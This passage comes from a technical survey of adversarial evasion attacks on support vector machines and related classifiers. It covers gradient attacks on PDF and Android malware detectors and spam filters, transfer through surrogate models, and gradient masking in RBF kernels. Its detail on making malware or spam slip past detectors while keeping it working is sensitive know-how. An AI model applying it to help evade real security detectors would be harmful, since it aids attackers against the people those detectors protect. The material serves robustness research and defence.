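where the sum runs over n benign examples x_i, d is a distance, h controls how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the term. The sum is a rough estimate of how densely benign examples populate the area around x. Biggio and colleagues call the term "mimicry", after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic.

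The term makes the path to a given score less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach it. According to the 2014 chapter, she may also overlook inputs that would evade the classifier in regions without benign examples.

Both of their experiments used the L1 distance, for which the printed gradient of this term contains x − x_i instead of the correct sign(x − x_i). For a given benign example, both versions move each feature in the same direction, but the printed one gives more weight to features that are further from the example's values.

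Biggio and colleagues illustrated the effect of the density term with handwritten digits. They trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST images of 3s and 7s and altered a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. They limited the L1 size of the change to 5,000 grey levels, or about 19.6 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and changed 10 grey levels per step for 500 steps. Without the density term, the SVM reliably classified the final image as a 7, but the image only weakly resembled one. With the term included at λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

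Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on the same two digits with ε = 0.25. Each pixel moves by at most a quarter of its range, but the changes across all 784 pixels can total up to 196 in L1 distance before clipping, ten times the limit here.

### The PDF experiment

For the main experiment, Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious PDF files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 benign ones from the web. They split the 1,000 files at random into a training set and a test set of 500 each, repeated this five times and averaged the results. Each of the about 100 features was the number of times a particular PDF keyword occurred in a file, capped at 100 so that a few unusual files would not dominate.

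Removing embedded content can corrupt a PDF, whereas adding content is fairly easy, so the experiment allowed features to increase but never decrease. The limit on changes was an L1 distance, here the total number of keywords added, and it ranged from 0 to 50.

A sign step would fit these constraints badly. The smallest possible increase is one keyword. If half of the 100 features lower the score when they increase, a single sign step adds 50 keywords, the largest change the experiment allowed.

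Biggio and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of benign files. They then measured the false negative rate, the share of malicious files that the classifier missed. Fixing the false positive rate makes the classifiers comparable, since any detector can catch more malware by flagging more files. But if about half of each test set was benign, 0.5 percent is only about one file, so a single odd benign file could have moved the threshold noticeably. Averaging over five splits reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

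The researchers ran the attack both with full knowledge of the target and with surrogate models. For each target and each split, they trained five surrogates, each on 100 files drawn at random from the test set, using the target's outputs as labels. The SVM surrogates used C = 100, which penalises training errors heavily, because the attacker wanted to reproduce the target's outputs as closely as possible.

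### What the attack achieved

The attack almost always succeeded against the linear SVM after 5 to 10 keyword additions, whatever the value of C. The gradient of a linear score is constant, so the attack kept adding the keyword that counted most towards the benign class and moved to the next only when that keyword's count reached its cap. With at most 50 additions and a cap of 100, the attack could switch keywords only in a file that already contained the first one more than 50 times.

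Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *More Is Never Less* why additions alone are so effective. A linear model sums the evidence from all features, so an attacker can add enough benign evidence to outweigh the malicious evidence without removing any of it. The paper also cites a later attack by Šrndić and Laskov on a different PDF detector, PDFRATE, in which inserted content reduced scores of nearly 100 percent to a median of about 33 percent.

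One defence is to allow no negative weights in a linear SVM. Adding features can then never lower the score, so this kind of attack becomes impossible, but the detector can no longer use benign features as evidence that a file is safe. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier malware detector of this type whose detection rate fell by about 13 percent. Their own detector, a neural network, uses only the strongest evidence for each of its internal features instead of adding the evidence up, and none of the five families of attacks in their benchmark evaded it.

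RBF SVMs were somewhat harder to evade than linear ones in the PDF experiment. Biggio and colleagues found no significant difference when they changed C from 1 to 0.1 or 100. They also varied γ, and a later section describes its effect on attacks.

The density term made the attack on the linear SVM less successful, because plain descent already worked and the term diverted the attacker from the direct path. But it significantly raised the success rate against an RBF SVM with γ = 1 when the attacker had full knowledge of the target. Without the term, descent had been stopping at local minima where the score was still positive.

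The scale of the features may explain this. If the SVM used the raw counts, two files that differ by one in each of ten keywords would have an RBF similarity of e^(−10), or about 0.00005, at γ = 1. The score would then be nearly flat in most places. The density term used the L1 distance with h = 10, which gives the same two files a similarity of e^(−1), or 0.37, so the attack still had a slope to follow. The 2014 chapter reports no significant benefit from the term when the attacker had only a surrogate of the RBF SVM, even though unreliable surrogates were one reason for introducing it.

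Surrogates were otherwise a good substitute for the target. Without the density term, attacks based on 100 files succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge. Results were similar when the surrogates were trained on the true labels, because the targets classified almost every file correctly anyway. However, the surrogate data came from the same collection as the target's training data, so an attacker who gathers files elsewhere might do worse. The surrogates were also the same type of model as their targets. The next section covers transfer between different types, which is a harder test.

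The neural network, which had one hidden layer, at first looked much more robust than either kind of SVM. For most malicious files, the descent stopped after a few steps because the score was almost flat. When Biggio and colleagues added the density term, the attack again had a direction to follow, and evasion became much more frequent. The network's apparent robustness was therefore largely gradient masking, in which nearby errors exist but the gradient does not lead to them.

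Part of the flatness came from the choice of score. The network passed a raw value h through the sigmoid function g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), and Biggio and colleagues differentiated the result. Its slope contains the factor g(1 − g), which is only about 0.00005 when h = 10. Dividing the gradient by its length would cancel this factor in exact arithmetic, but a full step would still change the score so little that the stopping rule could end the attack. Differentiating h would have avoided this problem, much as differentiating an SVM's score avoids the flat part of the hinge loss. The hidden units could still have been flat, because they also used sigmoids.

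Biggio and colleagues concluded that a classifier would be safer if its boundary fitted tightly around the benign class. An attacker would then have to make a malicious file closely resemble benign ones, which may be impossible if the file must still contain a working exploit. The researchers expected such a classifier to raise more false alarms.

### From feature vectors to working files

In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues altered lists of keyword counts and did not report building or opening the corresponding files. They argued that such files would be easy to make because an attacker can add the keywords directly. They warned that this is not true of all features. N-grams, for example, are short overlapping sequences of bytes or characters, so changing one count usually changes several others.

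*REPLICANT* (2026) calls this the inverse mapping problem. Feature extraction discards information, so it generally can't be reversed to turn an altered vector back into a program, or differentiated. Researchers therefore distinguish feature-space attacks, which edit the vector, from problem-space attacks, which edit the real object and extract its features again.

According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for a problem-space attack. The attacker must use only changes available to her, preserve what the object does, keep it plausible, and ensure that the changes survive any preprocessing. They also described side-effect features, which change along with the feature the attacker meant to change. If an edit removes a feature with a weight of 0.8 but also adds another with the same weight, the score stays the same, even though the gradient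 ranks the removal highly.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) tested how much these conditions protect two linear SVMs that detect Android malware. Drebin uses yes/no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission, and SecSVM is a version designed to resist evasion. Both used 10,000 features and were trained on 89,335 apps from 2014 to 2017. The attackers had full knowledge of the models and could change up to 50 features in each of 100 malicious apps.

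The attack evaded both detectors every time. It changed an average of 1.0 features for Drebin and 6.2 for SecSVM, the same as an idealised attack that edited the feature vectors without building real apps.

Whether the altered apps counted as still working depended heavily on the test. Scano and colleagues checked whether each app installed, whether it ran without errors, and whether it made the same monitored system calls as the original. They applied the same tests to Pierazzi and colleagues' 2020 attack, whose code they had to repair twice, and to a set of apps published with another attack, ADE.

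| Attack | Installed | Ran without errors | Behaved like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scano and colleagues | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

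Every app in the table installed, so a study that checked only installation would have counted them all as successes. One result is 38 in the paper's text but 32 in its table. Scano and colleagues repaired the competing attack themselves, and someone else might have made it work better. They attribute two of their own attack's four failures to a tool that broke even unmodified apps, and the other two to gaps in the monitoring.

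The attacks also differed in how much they changed each app. Scano and colleagues' attack modified an average of 8.6 components per app and increased app size by 0.17 percent. The repaired version of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack modified 913.5 components and increased app size by almost 24 percent, mostly through side effects.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* states that success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what an attacker can achieve with real objects. The Android results show that this overestimate can be small. Many of Drebin's features correspond to a single component of an app, which an attacker can change with few side effects, and 46 of the 50 apps tested both evaded detection and kept working. For Drebin, results in feature space gave a reasonable estimate of the real risk, while the older attack tools made the detector look safer than it was.

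Competitions have begun to measure the two kinds of attack separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes one for Android malware detectors, which must first flag no more than 1 percent of benign apps. One track measures how much malware a detector still catches after an attacker has changed 25, 50 or 100 features. This is close to the design Biggio and colleagues used for PDFs. A second track uses altered apps.

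Network intrusion detectors give the attacker less freedom, because some of their features are calculated from others. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* gives the example of packet counts, which constrain the number of bytes per packet. A connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes averages 500 bytes per packet. If a sign step raises all three values by 10 percent, the record shows 11 packets, 5,500 bytes and an average of 550, which no real connection could produce, because 5,500 divided by 11 is 500. Clipping each feature to its own range would not catch the error, since each value is plausible by itself.

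*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) notes that feature-space attacks often assume their altered records correspond to feasible traffic. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) enforced the rules of valid traffic in attacks on machine-learning detectors, and the severity of most attacks fell by between 52.49 and 99.84 percent. It judged FGSM and PGD less suitable under these rules because they tend to change every attribute of the traffic, but some other attacks remained relatively effective.

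## A normalised weight step for SVMs with several classes, 2016

The detectors in the previous section separated malicious files from benign ones. A digit recogniser has ten classes, but a single SVM can separate only two, so the designer must combine several SVMs and an attacker must choose which of their scores to change. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, proposed a one-step attack for this case. They also tested how often inputs made to fool an SVM fool other kinds of model, and vice versa.

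### Combining two-class SVMs

One-vs-rest trains one SVM per class, with that class as positive and all the others as negative. Ten digits require ten SVMs, and the predicted digit is the one whose SVM gives the highest score. One-vs-one trains an SVM for every pair of classes, or 45 for ten digits. Each SVM chooses between its two digits, and the prediction is the digit chosen most often. In scikit-learn, `LinearSVC` uses one-vs-rest by default, while `SVC`, which supports kernels, trains one-vs-one.

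Under one-vs-one, an attacker can often target just one SVM. Suppose an image of a 3 gets nine votes for 3 and eight for 8, because 8 lost only to 3. If the attacker flips the decision of the 3-vs-8 SVM and the other votes stay the same, the prediction becomes 8, so the attack on a binary SVM also works here. Under one-vs-rest, the prediction comes from comparing the SVMs' scores, so no single SVM determines it.

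### The step and its description

Papernot and colleagues attacked a linear one-vs-rest SVM. If k is the correct class and w_k is the weight vector of its SVM, the altered input is

x′ = x − ε w_k / ‖w_k‖₂

The step has an L2 length of ε and lowers the score of class k by ε‖w_k‖₂. For example, if w_k = (3, −4), which has length 5, a step with ε = 0.5 changes the input by (−0.3, 0.4) and lowers the score by 2.5.

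Like FGSM, the attack takes one step, without a search. FGSM moves every feature by the same amount, while this attack fixes the step's L2 norm and moves each feature in proportion to its weight. Papernot and colleagues present it as needing less computation than the 2013 evasion attack, which solves an optimisation problem. For a linear SVM the reduction is modest, because repeated descent would follow the same straight line.

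The paper's description of the attack contains two slips. One is the statement that the attack moves the input "in the direction orthogonal to the weight vector". The formula moves it along the weight vector, which is orthogonal to the decision boundary. A step orthogonal to w_k would leave the score of class k unchanged.

Papernot and colleagues also list SVMs as non-differentiable, together with decision trees, and logistic regression as differentiable. But the predicted label is a step function for both SVMs and logistic regression. The SVM's score, which the one-vs-rest scheme needs to choose a class, has the gradient w_k everywhere. The classification matters because they later use differentiability to explain their results.

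### The gap to the runner-up

The prediction changes when another class j scores higher than the correct class k, so the best attack reduces the gap g_k(x) − g_j(x) rather than g_k(x) alone. The gradient of the gap is w_k − w_j, so the best direction under an L2 limit is −(w_k − w_j).

Take two classes with w_1 = (2, 1) and w_2 = (2, −1), where class 1 is correct. A step of length 1 has these effects:

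| Direction of the step | Change in g_1 | Change in g_2 | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −w_1 | −2.24 | −1.34 | −0.89 |
| −(w_1 − w_2) | −1.00 | +1.00 | −2.00 |

The first step lowers the score of class 1 by more than twice as much as the second, but most of that drop doesn't narrow the gap between the classes because the first feature affects both scores in the same way. The second step changes only the feature that affects the two scores differently.

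The step can even widen the gap between class k and another class j, which happens whenever w_j·w_k is larger than ‖w_k‖₂². If w_2 were (4, 2), for example, moving along −w_1 would lower g_1 by 2.24 and g_2 by 4.47, so class 2 could never overtake class 1. The attack might still succeed if a third class overtook class 1.

To find the shortest L2 change, the attacker divides the score gap to each other class by ‖w_k − w_j‖₂ and moves the input toward the class with the smallest quotient. With ten digits, the attacker compares nine quotients. For a kernel SVM, the quotient only approximates the distance, for reasons given in the next section.

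The version for an L-infinity limit is

x′ = x − ε sign(w_k − w_j)

and the gap falls by ε‖w_k − w_j‖₁. With w_1 = (2, 1) and w_2 = (2, −1), it falls by 2ε. Using the signs of w_1 alone happens to do equally well here, since the wasted movement in the first feature costs nothing under this norm. With w_2 = (3, −1), however, the difference is (−1, 2). The correct sign step raises the first feature, lowers the second and closes the gap by 3ε, while a step based on w_1 alone lowers both features and closes it by only ε.

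As in the binary case, this result gives an exact test of robustness. A linear one-vs-rest SVM classifies an input correctly under every L-infinity change of size ε when the correct class k outscores each rival j by more than ε‖w_k − w_j‖₁.

FGSM is guaranteed to find the most damaging change to a logistic regression input under the L-infinity norm only when there are two classes, although Papernot and colleagues state this for multi-class logistic regression generally. With more classes, the gradient of the usual loss weights each rival class by the probability that the model currently gives it, so FGSM may miss a rival that looks unlikely at x but is the easiest to reach.

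Suppose there is one feature, and the correct class has a constant score of 0. Rival class A scores −1 and gains 1 for each unit that the feature rises. Rival class B scores −2.5 and gains 3 for each unit that it falls. The loss gradient points in the direction that increases A's score, so FGSM with ε = 0.9 raises the feature. A's score rises to −0.1, which is still below 0, so the prediction doesn't change. Lowering the feature by 0.9 would have raised B's score to 0.2 and changed the prediction.

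### Transfer between digit classifiers

Papernot and colleagues tested transfer on MNIST with five kinds of classifier: a convolutional neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training image. They used FGSM on the network, on logistic regression and on a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which has a gradient. They used a separate attack on the decision tree, which searches for a nearby leaf with a different label and changes the features on the path to it.

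The first experiment used 50,000 training images, split into five disjoint sets of 10,000, and one model of each kind was trained on each set. For each model, 10,000 test images were altered to fool it and then tried on the other four models of the same kind. More than 94 percent of the altered images transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49 percent between neural networks. For SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, transfer was less consistent, and the targeted model differed more clearly from the other four.

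Papernot and colleagues suggest that SVMs resist transfer because their training maximises the gap between classes. They also conclude that differentiable models are more vulnerable to this kind of transfer than non-differentiable ones, which depends partly on counting SVMs as non-differentiable. The size of the changes offers a simpler explanation. FGSM used ε = 0.3, which limits the change to each pixel, and the SVM attack used ε = 1.5, which is the L2 length of the whole change. Each value was tuned to fool the model under attack on nearly every image.

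In the second experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images and tried to compare the attacks at similar sizes of change. They used ε = 0.25 for FGSM and ε = 5 for the SVM, which gave an average L1 change of 11.5 percent for both. This presumably means 11.5 percent of the brightness range per pixel, or a total of about 90 over 784 pixels. They could not adjust the decision-tree attack in this way, and its average change was only 1.05 percent.

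If every pixel had moved by 0.25, the average change would have been 25 percent. The reported average was less than half of that, probably because most MNIST pixels are black and cannot get any darker. If 46 percent of the pixels moved by the full 0.25 and the rest did not change, the average would match the reported one, and the L2 length of the change would be about 4.7, close to the 5 used for the SVM. On the same assumption, the sign step in the first experiment had an L2 length of about 5.7, nearly four times that of the SVM step. SVM images may have transferred less often simply because the attacker had changed them less.

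The second experiment produced a matrix of each model's error rates on the images made for every model, including itself. The SVM misclassified 91.43 percent of the images made for logistic regression. This high rate is unsurprising because both models are linear and were trained on the same 50,000 images, so their weights probably point in similar directions. An attacker without access to the target's training data might cause fewer errors.

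The decision tree was the most vulnerable, with error rates from 47.20 to 89.29 percent, and the neural network was the least, with 0.82 to 38.27 percent. Papernot and colleagues also tested an ensemble in which all five models vote, and its error rate was highest, at 44.14 percent, on the images made for logistic regression. Images made for the SVM therefore fooled the decision tree at least 47.20 percent of the time, the network at most 38.27 percent and the ensemble at most 44.14 percent. Papernot and colleagues call transfer from the SVM strong, but it evidently depended heavily on the target.

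FGSM at ε = 0.25 fooled the network at most 38.27 percent of the time across its column in the matrix, which includes images made for the network itself. The network therefore resisted transferred images partly because it resisted this one-step attack at this size. A stronger attack on the same network could have produced a different ranking.

### SVMs as substitutes

An attacker who cannot see the target's parameters first needs a surrogate, which Papernot and colleagues call a substitute. They started with 100 MNIST test images, used the target to label them and trained a substitute on the results. To find the target's decision boundaries, they then shifted each image slightly along the substitute's gradient, labelled the new images with the target, added them to the training set and trained the substitute again.

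Neural networks and logistic regression worked well as substitutes for an SVM. Their best versions matched 83.79 and 82.19 percent of the SVM's labels on the test set, respectively. An SVM substitute matched 79.80 percent of another SVM's labels, but only 11.98 percent of the neural network's and 11.97 percent of logistic regression's. Guessing at random among ten digits would match about 10 percent.

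Papernot and colleagues suggest that the way SVMs train and the boundaries they learn may be responsible. The shape of the boundaries is an unlikely cause, because logistic regression also draws flat boundaries, and even the basic version of a logistic regression substitute matched 72.00 percent of the labels of a logistic regression target. The method of choosing new images is a more plausible cause. The printed formula for SVM substitutes multiplies the normalised weight vector by the image. This may be a misprint, but if the code also multiplied them pixel by pixel, black pixels would never have changed.

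The researchers therefore left SVMs out of their attacks on commercial services. They used 800 queries to train a logistic regression substitute, then used it to craft FGSM images at ε = 0.3. A digit classifier hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19 percent of these images, and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94 percent. Amazon's documentation showed that its classifier was a form of logistic regression, so the Amazon result is closer to transfer between two models of the same kind.

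### Why attacks transfer

Papernot and colleagues measured transfer without offering a theory of it. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived one from the same linear approximation that underlies FGSM. They use −y g(x) as the attacker's loss, so a rise in the loss is a fall in the margin. If the attacker takes the best L2 step of size ε on a surrogate, the target's loss rises by approximately

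ε ‖∇ℓ‖₂ cos θ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input and θ is the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. If the two gradients point the same way, the attack does as much damage as one with full knowledge of the target. If they are perpendicular, it does none. For two linear SVMs the formula is exact, with ‖w‖₂ as the size of the gradient.

For the sign step, a similar calculation shows that the margin of a linear target w falls by ε w·sign(ŵ), where ŵ is the surrogate. Each feature adds ε|w_i| to the fall if its signs in w and ŵ agree, and subtracts the same amount if they disagree. A surrogate with the right signs on features that carry 80 percent of ‖w‖₁, and the wrong signs on the rest, achieves 60 percent of the maximum fall. The surrogate therefore needs the right signs on the features that matter most to the target, but its weights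 don't have to be accurate.

Besides gradient size and alignment, Demontis and colleagues identify a third influence, how much the surrogate's loss varies across training samples. If it varies a lot, an input that fools the surrogate may depend on a quirk of the surrogate's training set that the target does not share.

They tested the theory on MNIST images of 8s and 9s. Each target learned from 5,900 images and each surrogate from a different 5,900, and the attacker made no queries to the target. The attack was projected gradient descent under an L2 limit. For every type of model, they compared a strongly regularised version, which training had pushed towards a simple function, with a weakly regularised one. In an SVM, a low C means strong regularisation. The table gives the target's error rate, in percent, at ε = 2:

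| Surrogate | Linear SVM, C = 100 | Linear SVM, C = 0.01 | RBF SVM, C = 100 | RBF SVM, C = 1 | Neural network, unregularised | Neural network, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, C = 100 | 27 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Linear SVM, C = 0.01 | 80 | 70 | 53 | 50 | 68 | 59 |
| RBF SVM, C = 100 | 63 | 51 | 48 | 38 | 56 | 48 |
| RBF SVM, C = 1 | 76 | 66 | 58 | 53 | 69 | 60 |
| Neural network, unregularised | 65 | 49 | 40 | 33 | 60 | 46 |
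| Neural network, regularised | 75 | 63 | 52 | 47 | 67 | 58 |
| None (full knowledge of the target) | 100 | 79 | 81 | 66 | 90 | 73 |

Surprisingly, the first column shows that an attacker who knew the target was a linear SVM with C = 100, and trained another with the same settings, would raise its error rate to only 27 percent, compared with 80 percent if she used C = 0.01. The difference comes from the gradients. Two linear SVMs with C = 100, trained on different images, had nearly perpendicular gradients, with an average cosine of just 0.14. Between a surrogate with C = 0.01 and a target with C = 100, the cosine was 0.32. An SVM with a high C fits details of its own training images, so two trained on different images fit different details.

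Setting C = 100 had done little harm to Biggio and colleagues' SVM surrogates in the PDF experiment, but it was a poor choice for a linear surrogate on these digits. A larger limit on the perturbation also makes up for a poorly chosen attack direction. At ε = 5, the surrogate with C = 100 raised the error of the matching target to 83 percent.

In the bottom row, where the attacker knows the target, stronger regularisation (a lower C) also helped the defender by reducing the error rates of both kinds of SVM. The difference was larger at ε = 1, where the linear SVM misclassified 96 percent of the images with C = 100 and 19 percent with C = 0.01. Demontis and colleagues attribute the lower error rates to smaller input gradients. They warn against comparing gradient sizes across different types of model, but the comparison makes sense between two SVMs because their training fixes the scale of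 the score in the same way.

At ε = 1, across all pairs of differentiable models, gradient alignment had a correlation of 0.91 with the success of the transferred attack relative to one with full knowledge of the target. On Drebin's Android malware features, with up to five features added to each app, the correlation was 0.69. Alignment is a useful guide to how well an attack will transfer, but an attacker cannot measure it without access to the target's gradients. Demontis and colleagues therefore advise using a strongly regularised surrogate when the target is unknown.

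Attacks crafted against SVMs also transferred to random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient. At ε = 1, attacks crafted on linear SVM surrogates raised the forests' error from 2 percent to between 43 and 54 percent. Demontis and colleagues found that some trees split on very low thresholds. One tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack changed the result by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross some of these thresholds. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where the L1 limit allowed only a few features to change.

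### From a neural network to SVMs on image features

SVMs for images often use hand-designed features instead of raw pixels. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, asked whether such features protect SVMs from attacks made on neural networks. They used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which divide a grey-scale image into small cells and record how strongly edges run in each direction in each one. Here "gradient" means the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not the slope of a score. Because the histogram groups similar directions, it could plausibly filter out small adversarial changes.

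Hsain and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on VGG16, a convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 photographs and L-infinity limits of 4/255 and 8/255. They extracted HOG features from the altered images and gave them to a linear SVM, an RBF SVM, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree and a small neural network. Across the classifiers and eight HOG settings, accuracy fell by between 16.6 and 59.1 percent of its original value. A classifier with an accuracy of 40 percent would therefore drop to about 33 percent at the low end and 16 percent at the high end.

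The classifiers were weak even before the attacks, with cross-validation accuracies of 41.3 percent for the linear SVM and 33.4 percent for the RBF SVM. The final classifiers were also trained on the clean versions of the images that the attacks altered. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore have occurred because the images no longer matched the training data, which even random changes could cause. The study shows that HOG features do not block the attacks, but it is less certain how much accuracy would fall on new images.

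FGSM did more damage than PGD to every non-neural classifier. Hsain and colleagues suspect that PGD overfits to VGG16 because its repeated steps exploit details of the network that HOG features do not preserve. This fits the finding by Demontis and colleagues that attacks tailored to a complex surrogate transfer poorly. But FGSM also moves nearly every pixel by the full limit, while PGD may move many by less, so FGSM may have disturbed the edges more simply because it changed the images more. Comparing the two attacks at equal L2 length would help separate these explanations.

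### Software for attacking SVMs

SecML, a Python library for testing the security of machine learning, supports projected gradient attacks on SVMs, so an attacker or tester does not have to derive these gradients by hand. The user can specify a surrogate separately from the target to test whether attacks transfer. The targets in SecML's tutorial *Transferability of Evasion Attacks* include linear and RBF SVMs, logistic regression, nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees.

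Another tutorial, SecML's *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models*, attacks a one-vs-rest RBF SVM (γ = 100) with three classes and two features. The SVM classifies 99 percent of the test points correctly. The attack can move a point by an L2 distance of at most 0.4, with features scaled from 0 to 1. Standard projected gradient descent needed 39 gradient evaluations to fool the SVM on the example point, while a version that searches for a good step length at each iteration needed 6.

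The tutorial describes the second version as much faster, but counting only gradients overstates the speedup for a kernel SVM. Searching for a step length requires extra evaluations of the score, and each takes about as much computation as a gradient. The comparison also covers only a single point in two dimensions.

Both attacks in the tutorial use either L1 or L2 limits, so neither is FGSM. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another Python library, wraps SVMs trained in scikit-learn so that general-purpose attacks, including FGSM, can use their gradients. A useful first test of any such library is to attack a linear SVM and compare the result with the exact worst case. If the attack falls short, it may be differentiating the hinge loss or ignoring the classes that compete with the correct one.

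## When the gradient misleads: RBF kernels of different widths

With an RBF kernel, unlike a linear one, the gradient is reliable only near the input. A larger γ makes the kernel narrower and shrinks the region where the gradient is reliable. A sign step that works at one value of γ can therefore fail at another, even if the decision boundary does not move.

### One boundary, two values of γ

Suppose an RBF SVM has one support vector at (0, 0) for class +1 and one at (2, 1) for class −1, each with a weight of 1, and b = 0. The score is the similarity to the first support vector minus the similarity to the second. It is zero at points equally far from both support vectors, which form the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2.5 for every γ. The attacker starts from x = (0.5, −0.2), which belongs to class +1, and can change each feature by at most ε = 0.6.

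| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at x | 0.707 | 0.235 |
| Direction that lowers the score fastest | (0.670, 0.017) | (1.173, −0.469) |
| Input after the sign step | (1.1, 0.4) | (1.1, −0.8) |
| Score after the sign step | −0.053 | 0.0001 |
| Predicted class | −1 | +1 |

Both margins are below 1, so for each SVM, FGSM takes the same step whether the attacker differentiates the hinge loss or the score. The step succeeds at γ = 0.5 and fails at γ = 5. Yet the SVM with γ = 5 would also have misclassified the input (1.1, 0.4), which it gives a score of −0.002.

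The second feature causes the failure. In that feature, the class +1 support vector lies 0.2 above the input and pushes it down, while the class −1 support vector lies 1.2 above it and pulls it up. The strength of each effect is the gap multiplied by the support vector's similarity to the input, so the upward pull is stronger only while the class +1 similarity is less than six times the class −1 similarity. The class +1 similarity is e^(3.4γ) times the other, where 3.4 is the difference between the squared distances, 3.69 and 0.29. This ratio reaches 6 at γ = ln 6 / 3.4, or about 0.527. The sign step therefore raises the second feature when γ is below that value and lowers it when γ is above. Yi Han and Ben Rubinstein give the general formula for two support vectors in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*.

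The gradient at γ = 5 is nearly twice as long as the one at γ = 0.5, and the step lowers the score by more than 99.9 percent. But the score falls because the input moves away from the class +1 support vector, which does not necessarily bring it closer to the other class.

Small gradients are usually not a problem for FGSM, because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The exception is a similarity so small that it rounds to zero, which happens in double precision when the exponent is below about −745. But taking the sign does not correct an entry that points the wrong way.

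The two SVMs classify every input identically, and for both the boundary lies at an L-infinity distance of 0.567 from x. A tester who ran only this attack would conclude that the SVM with γ = 0.5 is vulnerable to changes of 0.6 and the one with γ = 5 is not, because gradient masking makes the second appear robust.

Taking smaller steps does not help in this example. PGD with sign steps moves the second feature down from the start, and the gradient keeps the same signs along the way, so the attack ends in the same corner. Random starting points help because the class +1 support vector pushes an input upward if the input starts above it. About 31 percent of starting points in the allowed square lead PGD to (1.1, 0.4), so ten random starts would all fail less than 3 percent of the time. With hundreds of features, good starting points may be much rarer.

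The failure also depends on b being zero. Far from all support vectors, the score approaches b, so the sign of b determines the class of points there. With b = −0.001, the step to (1.1, −0.8) would have succeeded, because moving away from class +1 would have been enough.

### Attack success on digits and spam

Han and Rubinstein first showed the problem on a small dataset with two features. They trained one SVM with γ = 100 and another with γ = 10,000, and both classified every test point correctly. Gradient descent moved two inputs to the first SVM's boundary. With the second SVM, the same inputs either moved away from the boundary or took many more steps to reach it.

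Han and Rubinstein then ran larger tests on MNIST, on the USPS collection of digits scanned from envelopes, and on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. The attack used gradient descent on the SVM's score and counted as a success if the SVM misclassified the input within 30 steps. They chose this limit because longer attacks altered the images enough for a person to notice easily.

For two-class SVMs trained on the digits 1 and 2 in MNIST, the results in percent were:

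| γ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.6 |
| Success in turning 1 into 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.1 | 36.3 | 1.5 |
| Predictor for 1 into 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68.4 | 35.0 | 0.1 |
| Success in turning 2 into 1 | 94.1 | 54.8 | 17.0 | 11.3 | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| Predictor for 2 into 1 | 100 | 100 | 59.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

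Raising the RBF kernel's γ from 0.1 to 0.125 cut the attack's success rate at turning a 1 into a 2 from 90.1 to 36.3 percent, with almost no loss of classifier accuracy. Han and Rubinstein call such a drop a phase transition. Against linear SVMs, the attack succeeded every time.

The direction of the attack also mattered. At γ = 0.05, the attack turned every 1 into a 2 but only 17 percent of 2s into 1s. Reporting a single success rate for an SVM can hide a difference this large between the two directions.

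On USPS, the success rate for turning a 2 into a 3 fell from 100 percent at γ = 0.01 to 26.9 percent at γ = 0.1. On Spambase, the success rate for making legitimate email look like spam fell from 61.7 percent at γ = 0.2 to 9.9 percent at γ = 100. The term "phase transition" suits the spam filter less well because the decline was spread over a 500-fold increase in γ.

The values of γ are not comparable across datasets, because γ multiplies squared distances, which depend on how the features are scaled. USPS pixels ranged from −1 to 1 and MNIST pixels from 0 to 1. Doubling the range of every pixel quadruples the squared distances, which has the same effect on the kernel as quadrupling γ.

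Small gradients probably don't explain the failures. Han and Rubinstein scaled each step so that the pixel with the largest gradient entry moved by 5 to 10 grey levels at first, and by more in later steps, however small the gradient was. If the same pixel had the largest entry at every step, it would move by at least 560 grey levels in 30 steps, more than twice its whole range. The steps were large enough to reach the other class, so their direction is more likely to be the problem.

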